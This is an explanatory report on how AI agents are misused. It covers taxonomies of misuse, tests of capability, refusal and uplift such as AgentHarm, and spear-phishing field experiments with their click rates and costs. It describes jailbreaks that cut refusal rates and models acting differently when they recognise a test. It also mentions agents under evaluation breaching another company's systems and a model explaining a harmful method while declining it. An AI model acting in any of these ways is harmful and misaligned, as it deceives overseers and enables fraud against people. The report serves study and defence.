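# How AI agents can be misused: phishing, vulnerability discovery, malicious code, mass content, non-consensual imagery and captured decisions

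## What counts as misuse, and where the list comes from

Misusing an AI system means intentionally using it to cause harm, whether or not the act is a crime. Cloning an executive's voice with AI to obtain a fraudulent bank transfer is misuse, and so is generating a nude picture of a colleague. Researchers began writing about misuse before they had many real cases. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) surveyed the threats they thought plausible within five years. At the time, they knew of no publicly documented cyberattack that had used AI, apart from experiments by security researchers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), a review of the research with over 100 expert contributors, found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers were using AI in cyber operations.

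An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans several steps towards a goal and takes them using tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or an email account. A plain chatbot, by contrast, answers a message and waits for the next one.

Most of the misuses discussed below come from "Malicious Uses", a chapter by Mikel Rodriguez, Iason Gabriel and colleagues in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). Gabriel, of Google DeepMind, edited the report with many others. Its term "advanced AI assistants" means roughly what people now call agents. At the time, the best publicly available assistants mostly took in and produced text, and Rodriguez and colleagues asked what would change for an attacker as developers added four things.

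Tool use is first on their list. An assistant with access to search, plugins and other programs can act on websites as well as read them, and one with a built-in code interpreter can run the code it writes, which extends what it can do beyond the functions its developer supplied. A multimodal assistant can take in or produce text, images, audio and video. Better reasoning and planning allow an assistant to work through tasks with many dependent steps. Memory, either a longer stretch of text that the model works from at once or a separate store of past material, lets an assistant tailor its work to a person. Memory also complicates testing, since a system that retains information may behave differently after it has been evaluated.

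Harassment shows why the combination of abilities matters more than any single one. An image generator can only make a humiliating picture. An assistant that can also plan and use tools could, as Gabriel and colleagues point out, choose the targets and spread the material through email and social media. Brundage and colleagues had observed that attackers ordinarily have to choose between hitting many people crudely and hitting a few people well, because tailoring takes skilled labour, and that automation makes this trade-off less strict. By 2026 assistants with these added abilities existed, and Bengio and colleagues listed agents as a type of general-purpose AI in their own right, with ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code among the examples.

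### Use, abuse and accident

Gabriel and colleagues distinguish malicious use, in which a person uses AI against someone else, from malicious abuse, in which the AI itself is the target. Examples of abuse include corrupting a model's training data and extracting private records from a model trained on them.

They credit the two terms to Brundage and colleagues, who in fact define only one, "malicious use". Brundage and colleagues say they define it loosely, to include every practice that aims to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. Their scope includes both people who deploy AI and people who compromise someone else's AI system. The two terms were being paired by November 2020, when Europol, a UN crime research institute and the security company Trend Micro published a joint report on "uses and abuses", as Riehle noted in *Report on Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial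 Intelligence*. Blauth, Gstrein and Zwitter then set out four types of each in a 2022 academic article.

One attacker can easily do both. They might abuse a model by tricking it into ignoring its safeguards (jailbreaking), then use it to write a fraudulent email.

Accidents are separate from misuse, although Blauth and colleagues list "unintended AI outcomes" among their types of abuse. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, built on that article's definition but excluded accidents. They count a model that invents a fact or gives a biased answer as malfunctioning, and they don't count harm as misuse when no actor behind it can be identified. Bengio and colleagues also separate malfunctions from malicious use. The harm alone doesn't show whether a system malfunctioned or was misused. In summer 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging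 Face, another AI company. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treated this as a case of misaligned goals. If a person had sent the agents to break in, the same breach would have been misuse.

Definitions of misuse also differ in how they treat intent. A fraudster wants money, and would presumably be just as happy if the victim never noticed the loss. Brundage and colleagues therefore judge outcomes "from the victim's point of view", so it is enough for the loss to be part of the plan. Marchal and colleagues use a broader definition, counting any deliberate use of generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) that may eventually lead to harm. Their cases therefore include two activist groups that recreated the voices of people killed in school shootings to press the US Congress to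 act on guns. From here on, this report uses "misuse" only where somebody means to bring about the harm, which excludes those activists.

The definition names no particular technology because the same ability often serves both good and bad ends, a property called dual use. Brundage and colleagues describe AI as dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is", and one of their examples is software that examines other software for flaws. A company may hire testers to attack its own network and report what they find, which is called penetration testing. A criminal using the same agent as the testers does much the same work without permission, and their requests may look identical. Safeguards that block too many security questions therefore hamper defenders, as Bengio and colleagues observe. The law doesn't settle what counts as misuse either, since Gabriel and colleagues include some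 practices that are not crimes but still compromise people's safety.

### Some terms from computer security

Phishing is posing as a person or organisation that someone trusts, typically in an email or other message, to get them to reveal information or take an action. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one person or organisation, using facts such as the target's employer or interests.

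A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its makers did not intend to allow, and an exploit is a working method of using that flaw. Someone who knows about a vulnerability may still be far from having an exploit for it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about and so has had zero days to repair. Malicious code, or malware, is software written to damage, spy on or take over a computer system. Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Phishing targets people, but an attack can combine it with these other methods, for instance when a phishing email delivers malware that relies on an exploit.

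### The list and what it mixes together

Gabriel and colleagues begin with offensive cyber operations, which are attacks that aim to get into computer systems, disrupt them or destroy them. This category includes spear phishing at scale, discovering software vulnerabilities and writing malicious code. The second category, "adversarial AI", covers attacks on AI systems, including getting round a model's safeguards, prompt injection (planting instructions in material that an assistant will read) and stealing a model or its training data. The list then covers harmful content in large volumes, non-consensual content such as sexual images of real people, and fraudulent services, meaning fake websites and apps that harvest card numbers and passwords. The last two entries are surveillance and censorship by authoritarian governments, and the delegation of decisions to malicious actors, where a person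 relies on an assistant's judgement without knowing whose wishes it serves.

The chapter presents this as a representative set of threats and says it is not exhaustive. The list seems to have grown during the writing. The chapter's opening synopsis names three dimensions of misuse (cyber operations, attacks on AI, and content at scale), and neither surveillance nor delegated decisions fits well into any of them.

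The sections below focus on six of the entries: spear phishing, vulnerability discovery, malicious code, mass content, non-consensual imagery and delegated decisions. The report covers fraudulent services with phishing, and it covers agents that carry out whole intrusions separately because they combine several of the cyber skills. The selection leaves out surveillance, in which a government uses agents to link scattered personal data and single out citizens to watch or harass. It also leaves out attacks on AI systems themselves, such as jailbreaking and model theft, which are abuse in the sense above.

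The entries are not all the same kind of thing, which makes them hard to count or compare. "Malicious code" names a means. Hardly anyone wants malware for its own sake; they want the money or secrets it will get them, and it has no victim until someone runs it. "Non-consensual imagery" names a harm, which may be complete as soon as the picture is made and certainly is once it circulates. "Content at scale" names a quantity, and the surveillance entry depends partly on who is doing the surveillance. A blackmail campaign that sends fake nude pictures in thousands of personal messages therefore belongs under at least three entries, and adding up incidents by entry would count it at least three times. The entries also have to be assessed differently, because the natural question about a means is how much more harm it lets a person do than their other options would (the uplift), while for a harm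 one can at least try to count the victims.

### Two other ways to sort the same acts

Marchal and colleagues started from media reports of incidents from January 2023 to March 2024. They searched manually and with a tool that monitors social media and news sites, and had 191 cases after removing duplicates and irrelevant items. Two of them independently read each report and recorded the tactic (what somebody did with the AI) and, where possible, the goal (what they wanted from it). The Gabriel list does not separate the two.

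Nearly nine in ten cases exploited what a system can do rather than attacking the system. The most common tactic was impersonation, which means taking on a real person's identity and acting in their name. Four related tactics also depict people: fake online personas, altered likenesses, sexual images of adults, and sexual images of children. Together, these five account for 137 of the 249 entries (55%) in the paper's table of tactics and goals, which has more entries than cases because a case could involve several tactics. The most common goals were to sway opinion, to make money from products and services, and to defraud. Most of the misuse needed very little technical skill.

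Keeping goals separate reveals a pattern that the Gabriel list cannot show. Of the 22 entries for sexual images of adults, 11 had profit as the goal and only eight had harassment, which suggests that much of this abuse is a business.

Cyberattacks, by contrast, are the goal in only three of the 249 entries, about 1%, and none of the ten tactics for exploiting a model's abilities is writing code or finding flaws in software. The low count doesn't show that such misuse was rare. Marchal and colleagues say that journalists favour sensational stories, and that some misuse, such as using AI to disguise malicious code, may never reach the press because companies keep it private. Their cases also date from a time when agents were much less capable, so the counts reflect press coverage of an early period of image, voice and text generation.

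Bengio and colleagues sort risks by broad area. They list malicious use alongside malfunctions and systemic risks (those that come from widespread deployment across society), and divide malicious use into four groups: AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. The Gabriel list has no entry for biological and chemical risks and mentions weapons only in passing. Such broad groups obscure differences between misuses. Voice-clone fraud, blackmail and non-consensual imagery are all in the first group, although they have different victims and need different remedies, and vulnerability discovery is grouped with malware under cyberattacks.

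The groups also overlap, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge of their categories in general. Deceptive messages that trick people out of money or passwords appear in three of the four. More awkwardly, the group on influence and manipulation includes unintended harms, such as emotional dependence on companion chatbots, even though it is listed under malicious use.

Five cases show how differently the schemes classify misuse. The first comes from Marchal and colleagues' collection. The rest are invented or generic, and some of the classifications are debatable.

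| Case | Gabriel and colleagues | Marchal and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finance worker pays out $25 million after a video call with imitations of co-workers | Spear phishing, or harmful content | Tactic: impersonation. Goal: fraud | Content and criminal activity |
| Someone sells fake sexual images of a celebrity | Non-consensual content | Tactic: intimate imagery. Goal: profit | Content and criminal activity |
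| A criminal uses an agent to find a zero-day | Vulnerability discovery | No matching tactic. Goal: cyberattack | Cyberattacks |
| An assistant's hidden controller nudges its users' choices | Delegated decisions | No clear match | Influence and manipulation |
| Someone seeks an AI's help to make a pathogen | No entry | No matching tactic | Biological and chemical risks |

The choice of scheme would most mislead a policymaker in the cyberattack row. Cyberattacks appear to be a minor part of AI misuse in the press reports of 2023 and early 2024, but Bengio and colleagues give them their own group. They could draw on later accounts from AI companies and security firms of what those firms had detected.

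## Four ways to assess a misuse risk

Press reports and companies' accounts of misuse they have detected are evidence about whether people are already doing harm with AI. Someone assessing a misuse risk may also want to know whether a system can do the harmful task (capability), whether it will when asked (willingness), and how much it helps compared with the person's other options (uplift). The answers to these four questions can differ, though people often treat them as one question. Nearly any chatbot can write a blackmail letter, but many would refuse. One that agreed would provide very little uplift, since a blackmailer can write the letter without help. Blackmailers might still use chatbots every day to save ten minutes.

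### Capability

A capability test measures whether a system can complete a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for one, when it doesn't refuse. Developers often run these tests on a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has had little or no training to refuse.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a test of this kind. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model.) The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 had to run an influence operation, meaning a coordinated, covert attempt to shift opinion or behaviour, on simulated social media platforms that banned accounts and limited posting as real ones do. The goal in one scenario was to depress turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate, and in the other to inflame divisions between groups. Over eight attempts at the hardest level, the model's median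 scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored 24 and 23.5.

Anthropic nevertheless calls the result inconclusive on whether the model can run deceptive campaigns from start to finish with almost no human oversight. Scores so close to the maximum no longer distinguish between levels of ability. The test is good evidence that the model can handle the logistics of a campaign. It is poor evidence that the campaign would work, because Claude simulated the targets, so the test couldn't show whether a real person would come to trust a fake persona or whether a changed belief would last.

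Low scores also need careful interpretation. An agent may fail because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, and a determined criminal might get better results from the same model. Both cautions apply to the tests of cyber skills in later sections, including those in simulated computer networks.

### Willingness

A willingness test measures whether a system carries out a harmful task when asked. The usual summary figure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. At first, researchers measured this almost entirely by asking chatbots harmful questions. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to agents. Most of the team worked at Gray Swan AI, a security company, or at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

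They wrote ten basic tasks for each of 11 kinds of harm: fraud, cybercrime, self-harm, harassment, sexual content, copyright, drugs, disinformation, hate, violence, and terrorism. Each of the 110 tasks comes in four versions, detailed or open-ended and with or without a hint about which tool to use first, for 440 in all. Every task is openly malicious and requires the agent to use two to eight different tools, usually feeding what it learns from one into the next.

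The tools are imitations, so the search tool returns prepared results and the email tool sends nothing. In one task the agent has to find a forger and order a fake passport by email, but the forger's website exists only inside the test. Using imitation tools makes the test cheap and safe to run, but it also makes the tasks easier than real ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the tasks as proxies for harm.

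A program computes the harm score by working through a checklist for each task. For the passport task, it checks whether the agent used all three necessary tools, used them in the right order, wrote to the right address, and asked for the passport in the email. A language model judges only the last point, and fixed rules decide the others. An agent that passes some of the checks gets partial credit, and the model's harm score is the average over all tasks. A separate AI judge determines the refusal rate by reading every message the agent wrote, because an agent sometimes refuses only after it has used several tools.

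An agent that rarely refuses harmful tasks isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may do them badly. Some jailbreaks make a model less capable as well as more compliant. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore paired each harmful task with a harmless version on the same subject. For the passport task, the harmless version is to report a lost passport to a consulate. If an agent does about as well on the harmful tasks it accepts as on the harmless versions, it has stayed competent. After a jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it didn't refuse and 82% on the harmless ones.

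The 2024 scores are now out of date. Without any jailbreak, Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the malicious requests and had a harm score of 82.2%. GPT-4o refused 48.9%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2%. A simple jailbreak, first written for chatbots, cut Claude's refusal rate to 16.7% and raised its harm score from 13.5% to 68.7%.

AgentHarm's limits still apply to newer models. All its requests are in English, and the user sends only one message. The requests also state their purpose openly, which a real fraudster would be unlikely to do. The test can show that a model fails to refuse in the most obvious cases, but a high refusal rate is little evidence of how the model would handle requests that look just like those of an honest security tester.

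### Refusal rates in 2026

Developers now run similar tests before releasing a model. Anthropic reports two for Mythos 5.1. In the first, the model works as a coding agent and receives 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware or software for secretly monitoring someone, and 61 benign or dual-use requests, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. The testers ran each request ten times. In the second, the model operates a computer and is given 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and abuse at scale.

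| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Benign and dual-use coding requests helped | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.7% |

Opus 5 refused least often as a coding agent and most often when operating a computer, so no single refusal rate describes a model. The gap between 90.3% and 90.7% is too small to mean anything, since it amounts to two or three of the 610 malicious runs. Comparing these figures with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 85.2% in 2024 doesn't measure two years of progress, because the tasks are different.

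The column for benign and dual-use requests is there because a model could refuse every malicious request by refusing everything. In June 2026 Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model from late September, reports that of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with benign and dual-use security work and refused malicious requests least often. The trade-off isn't fixed, though, since Mythos 5 refused as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5 while helping with more of the legitimate ones.

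Counting refusals also assumes that a refusal is easy to recognise. In a separate test on elections, a user repeatedly asked Mythos 5.1 for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model declined every time, but Anthropic noticed that while declining, it described how to make one. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw the reverse in GPT-4o, which sometimes accepted a task to encourage self-harm and then wrote a post discouraging self-harm. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) also points out that an agent that refuses halfway through a task may already have gathered information or called outside services.

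A refusal rate holds only for the conditions of the test. Hadeliya and colleagues reran part of AgentHarm on newer models and found that refusal rates can rise or fall with the length of the context. Repeated attempts also help an attacker. When Andriushchenko and colleagues gave the jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet five tries at each task and kept the best, its harm score rose from an average of 65.1% to 79.7%.

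A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that in 43% of transcripts from a behavioural audit, the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the effect makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The audit covers conduct in general, not only refusals, but if a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its measured refusal rate will overstate how often it refuses in real use.

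The rates in the table may also understate the protection, because the testers left out the safeguards that surround the model in ordinary use. These include classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, and they can matter more than the model's own refusals. For example, Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that both products use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A capability test of the model without its safeguards would give the same result for both products, although a criminal would get much less out of Fable.

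### Uplift

Uplift is a comparison, so it takes two numbers. Let *p*₁ be the probability that a person succeeds with the AI, and *p*₀ the probability that the same person succeeds with the best other means available to them. Then, for a single attempt:

uplift = *p*₁ − *p*₀

A capability test score measures how often the model completes its part of the work under test conditions. It differs from both of these numbers, because the rest of the crime may depend on other things.

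Success per attempt is also only one part of the harm. Over a month, say, or a year:

expected harm = attempts × probability of success × damage per success

A model can be highly capable at a harmful task but provide little uplift, as an invented example shows. A fraudster sends companies 100 fake invoices a month. Companies pay 2% of them, at $5,000 each, so the expected harm is 100 × 0.02 × $5,000 = $10,000 a month. A new model produces a convincing invoice in 95 of 100 tests, which is a high capability score. But the fraudster's old template was also convincing, and most of the invoices fail because companies check them against their orders. With the model, companies pay 2.1% of the invoices, so the uplift is 0.1 percentage points and the expected harm rises to $10,500 a month.

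In another invented case, the fraudster uses an agent that doesn't improve the invoices but finds companies and sends the emails by itself. The fraudster now sends 1,000 invoices a month instead of 100, and 2% still get paid. Expected harm rises tenfold, to 1,000 × 0.02 × $5,000 = $100,000. The difference in success probabilities is zero, so an assessor who looked only at success per attempt would miss the entire increase.

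The three factors aren't independent. If fake invoices became ten times as common, companies would probably check more carefully and the success rate would fall. Average damage can also hide a small chance of an enormous loss, which is the main worry for some kinds of attack.

Much of the disagreement about uplift is about what counts as "other means". If a criminal who is refused by one model can turn to a rival that is almost as good, each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds almost nothing, even though AI as a whole adds a great deal. A company deciding whether to release one more model has some reason to compare it with what is already available, including open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A government that wants to know how AI has affected crime needs to compare current crime with what it would be without any of these models. Uplift also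 depends on the user's skill, since a model that makes a novice dangerous may save an expert only a little work.

The most direct way to measure uplift is an experiment that randomly assigns people to work with or without the AI. Field experiments on phishing, described in the next section, can measure success rates on real people. For more dangerous tasks, testers often rely on estimates. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which participants worked with Mythos 5.2 on one of two scientific scenarios. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for the work in the equivalent exercise with Opus 5.5.

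These are people's guesses about *p*₀, and someone who has just worked with a capable assistant may well underestimate what they could have done alone. No report from the exercise has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and saving time on a bad plan helps an attacker little. Mowshowitz agrees that the model fell short of the threshold for more serious biological risk, but is not convinced that this method would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

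If a model without safeguards, given good tools, still fails a capability test, it probably gives little uplift to anyone attempting that task, but if it succeeds, the uplift could be small or large. This explains the cautious wording Bengio and colleagues use when describing why several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025. The companies' tests "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, which is weaker than finding that they would.

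### Observed misuse

Much of the detailed evidence on actual misuse comes from threat reports, in which a company or agency describes misuse it detected. A recent example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that the company's Threat Intelligence team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs).

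To produce such a report, investigators identify suspicious activity on the company's service and work out what the people behind it were doing. They compare the methods and targets with what others have published to judge who those people are. Anthropic linked one group to Russian espionage this way. The company also stops the activity, uses what it learned to improve its safeguards, and shares information with authorities and other firms when it thinks that's appropriate. Then it chooses which cases to write up.

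Unlike a laboratory test, a well-documented case shows that somebody wanted to misuse the system in this way, that the system was capable enough to be useful, and that the safeguards didn't stop the misuse in time. It can't show how often such misuse happens, because the cases we know about have passed through three filters.

A company sees only its own service. Anthropic can't observe what someone does with a rival's model or with an open-weight model on their own computer, and it sees only part of an operation that uses several systems. It also catches only some of the misuse on its own service. In one case an attacker used a victim's stolen AI credentials for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and such activity can look like the victim's own. Anthropic says the cases it publishes "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified.

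The filters distort the picture in different directions. Careless offenders are probably easier to detect than careful ones, while ambitious operations are more likely to be published than routine ones. Nobody outside the company can tell how far these effects cancel out. If next year's report describes twice as many cases, misuse may have doubled, or the investigators may have become better at finding it. Counts of banned accounts, covered in the section on intrusions, are less selective than a handful of case studies but still leave out undetected misuse.

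An absence of cases is just as hard to interpret. Apart from one instance of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models, only of the less heavily guarded Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The stronger safeguards may have worked, offenders may have found the other models good enough, or some misuse of the stronger models may have gone unnoticed.

Anthropic also tries to measure uplift in its cases, in terms of speed, scale and depth. Speed and scale mostly raise the number of attempts in the formula above. Depth, which the company uses for both an attacker's knowledge and an attack's reach, could raise the chance of success or the damage.

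Each of the three still needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and a criminal investigation has no control group. In one case, suspected affiliates of the data-theft group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The timing is an observation, but the claim that campaigns like this would have needed many skilled people a year earlier is the investigators' judgement. They are well placed to make it, but outsiders can't check it against the same crime committed without AI. Victims' losses are also uncertain because some details come from the criminals, who have an interest in exaggerating. At an energy company, for instance, the attackers claimed they could remotely control the current in customers' electric-car chargers.

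Threat reports therefore leave a large gap in what we know about the overall amount of harm, and other sources don't yet fill it. Bengio and colleagues consider the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery well documented, but find that there is still little systematic data on how common and severe these harms are.

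## Spear phishing and automated fraud

Generic phishing sends everyone the same message, such as a fake password warning, while spear phishing tailors the message to each target. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, repeat the common comparison of generic phishing to a shotgun blast and spear phishing to a sniper's shot. Either can succeed if the recipient makes one mistake, such as clicking a link, opening a file or typing in a password. A romance or investment scam takes longer, because the scammer talks to the victim for days or weeks to build trust before asking for money.

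Spear phishers used to have to research each target themselves, and romance scammers had to answer their victims day after day, which limited how many people they could target. An agent with a search tool can research every person on a list, and a language model can write the emails or keep thousands of conversations going. Anderljung and Hazell describe an earlier system, from 2018, that sent phishing tweets tailored to each target. It worked much faster than a person and, in a small experiment, had a similar click rate.

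### Two experiments on real inboxes

Two teams have since measured how people respond to emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 people in and around universities for *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, offering each $5. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field and agreed to receive what the team called targeted marketing emails. The team then randomly assigned them to four groups.

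The control group got lightly adapted spam. A second group got emails written by human experts, who posed as a well-known researcher inviting applications to a cross-disciplinary project. For the fully automated group, an agent built on GPT-4o compiled a profile of each person from online searches, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it to write an email. The remaining volunteers got emails from the same system, but two of the researchers could correct them before they were sent. The agent found correct and sufficient information in 88% of cases.

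For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues worked with a German university that regularly trains its staff to spot phishing. They collected 7,741 public staff email addresses and found information about 4,010 of the people by searching the web for their addresses. Of these, 3,310 got an automated personalised email, and 100 got one that a senior researcher wrote by hand from the same information. Everyone else got a generic email, either a password-reset template or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

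| Share of recipients who clicked | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic email from an existing example | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic email by AI | not tested | 3.7% |
| Personalised email, fully automated | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised email by AI with human help | 56% | not tested |
| Email by a human expert | 54% | 24.2% |

Automated personalised emails did much better than generic ones in both experiments. Czybik and colleagues put the improvement at almost three times, which is probably too high. Everyone who got a personalised email had some public information online, while most of those who got a generic one had none. About 600 people with public information did get generic emails, as a check, and their click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% depending on the email and on how much information was available. Personalisation by itself may therefore have done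 little more than double the clicks. (The 10.0% is also a share of emails sent, while the other rates are shares of emails delivered, but this hardly matters. As a share of emails delivered, it would be 10.4%.)

### Why the experiments disagree about human experts

The automated emails matched the experts' emails in Heiding and colleagues' experiment but got less than half as many clicks in Czybik and colleagues'. Much of this difference probably comes from how far the experts personalised their emails. Heiding and colleagues' experts described a project meant to appeal to people in many fields, whereas the AI emails drew on each person's own work. About 40% of the people in the AI groups who explained their reaction said the personalisation made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group. Czybik and colleagues' researcher wrote to each of the 100 people individually,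 so the human and the AI were attempting the same task.

The studies also used different AI systems. Heiding and colleagues used leading commercial models of 2024, and their volunteers had already told them what they worked on. Czybik and colleagues started from an email address alone and ran small open-weight models on their own hardware, as they thought a cautious criminal would. Those models handled long profiles badly, tending to paraphrase them and drift off the subject instead of picking out a few telling facts. People with the most public information clicked only 6.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for those with little and 12.1% for those with a moderate amount. In a small trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles.

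Every rate was higher in the smaller experiment because the volunteers were expecting emails, whereas the university staff had received a briefing a week before the first phishing email, with instructions to delete anything suspicious. This difference does not explain why the ranking changed.

Finally, 101 people are too few to show that AI and experts are equally good. The automated group had only 26 people, so its click rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 35% and 71%. The experts' rate is also hard to interpret because a formatting error affected the links in 11 of their 24 emails. For some reason those emails did better, with 72% of recipients clicking, compared with 38% (five of 13) for the emails without the error.

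Czybik and colleagues therefore provide the better comparison between a human writer and a model, but the model they tested was weak. Models have improved a great deal since both experiments, so the human writer's lead has probably shrunk.

### Consent

People who expect a phishing email will look out for it, so both teams had to withhold some information from participants. A university ethics board allowed Heiding and colleagues to conceal that the emails would imitate phishing and that the researchers would record clicks. They explained everything to participants afterwards and report that nobody complained.

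Czybik and colleagues had no such board to apply to, so they got approval from the data protection officers, the university's administration and security officer, and an elected staff council. Because the emails were part of compulsory training, the team did not ask for consent and staff could not opt out. The council insisted on anonymous click records so that the university could not punish anyone for clicking, which also meant that nobody could withdraw their data later. Czybik and colleagues argue that the added risk was small, since the staff would have received generic phishing emails anyway and a person checked each personalised one. This is a good defence of the emails but a weaker one of profiling thousands of employees without their consent, although the team kept the profiles on its own servers and promised to delete them.

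These choices also affected the results. The study that asked for consent tested volunteers who were expecting emails, while the one that used compulsory training tested an ordinary workforce that was on its guard. Partly for this reason, Czybik and colleagues regard their rates as a lower bound. Neither team has published its code.

### The price of a click

Czybik and colleagues estimate that an attacker could send personalised emails to all 3,310 people for about $150. Of these people, 330 clicked:

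$150 ÷ 330 clicks ≈ $0.45 per click

Elsewhere they put the cost of preparing 4,010 emails at about $120, which would bring the price down to about $0.30 per click.

Heiding and colleagues' senior researcher spent five minutes looking up each person and two minutes writing each email. The 100 emails took 11 hours and 40 minutes and drew 24 clicks, so each click took 29 minutes of work. The cost per click depends heavily on the wage, and the researchers' calculations use both the US average of $34.55 an hour and a global average of $2.25. At the US wage, a click from a manually written email costs about $17, or 37 times as much as a click from an automated one. At the global wage, it costs $1.09, less than two and a half times as much.

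For a criminal with access to cheap labour, the main advantage of automation is volume. One person would need almost ten weeks of full-time work to write to all 3,310 people, while the automated system prepared 4,010 emails in about two days on a single graphics card. In the previous section's formula for expected harm, automation cut the chance of success per attempt by more than half but multiplied the number of attempts by 33. But for an attacker who wants one particular person, such as a company's finance director, raising the chance of a click from 10% to 24% is worth much more than saving a few dollars.

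A click is not yet a loss, though. In both experiments the link led to a harmless page, so we don't know how many people would have gone on to enter a password or open a file. Czybik and colleagues had also arranged for the university's spam filter to let their emails through. Heiding and colleagues try to get from clicks to money with a simple model:

revenue per email = *m* × *p* × *q*

Here *m* is the payoff from a successful attack, *p* the probability of a click, and *q* the probability that a click leads to a payoff. They take *m* to be $136, an industry estimate. They found no credible estimate of *q* for phishing, so they used one from legitimate online marketing, where about 2.35% of clicks typically lead to a sale. An automated email then brings in 136 × 0.538 × 0.0235 = $1.72 on average, and an expert's email brings in $1.73.

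The revenue is almost the same, but they assume that each expert email takes 30 minutes of human time and each automated one takes one minute. After costs, including the $2.25 an hour that the phisher could have earned elsewhere, the profit is about $98 an hour with automation and $1.20 without it.

These profits depend on click rates from volunteers. At Czybik and colleagues' 10% rate, an automated email would bring in 32 cents, still well above the roughly five cents it costs to produce and send. Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the system would take 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120. An attacker would recover that after about 9,900 emails at their click rate, but only after roughly 70,000 at 10%. With the coding agents of late 2026, building such a system would probably take far less time. The model leaves out the work of turning a click into money, so it overstates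 the profit at either rate.

### The marketing email that looks like phishing

A false sender and a harmful purpose make an email phishing, and the model that writes the text may be unable to detect either. Suppose a software company uses an agent to find a biologist's latest paper and a model to write her an email, which mentions the paper and invites her to try a program for analysing that kind of data. This isn't spear phishing if the company is genuine and the link leads to the program, but a fraudster could send her the same text with a harmful link.

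Anderljung and Hazell made this point in 2023 to explain why refusals are a poor defence. A model that refused to write anything usable for spear phishing would also refuse a lot of ordinary business correspondence. They added that a motivated attacker could retrain a model to write spear phishing emails anyway. Heiding and colleagues also found refusals easy to get around. Most models declined openly malicious requests, but none ever refused to research a target.

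In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 requests for a personalised email come from fraudsters. A filter blocks 90% of the fraudulent requests and mistakenly blocks 5% of the honest ones. It therefore blocks 90 fraudulent requests and 4,995 honest ones, or about 55 honest requests for every fraudulent one. Even this result assumes that the filter can usually tell fraudulent requests from honest ones, and the biologist's email is a reason to doubt that.

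Anderljung and Hazell suggest looking at patterns of use instead. If people can reach a powerful model only through its developer's service, the developer can log suspicious requests and investigate customers who keep producing text suited to phishing. A batch of 5,000 emails from 40 supposed senders might reveal misuse even though a single email to a biologist would not. But this works only for models that the developer hosts, and Czybik and colleagues generated all their personalised emails with open-weight models on their own hardware.

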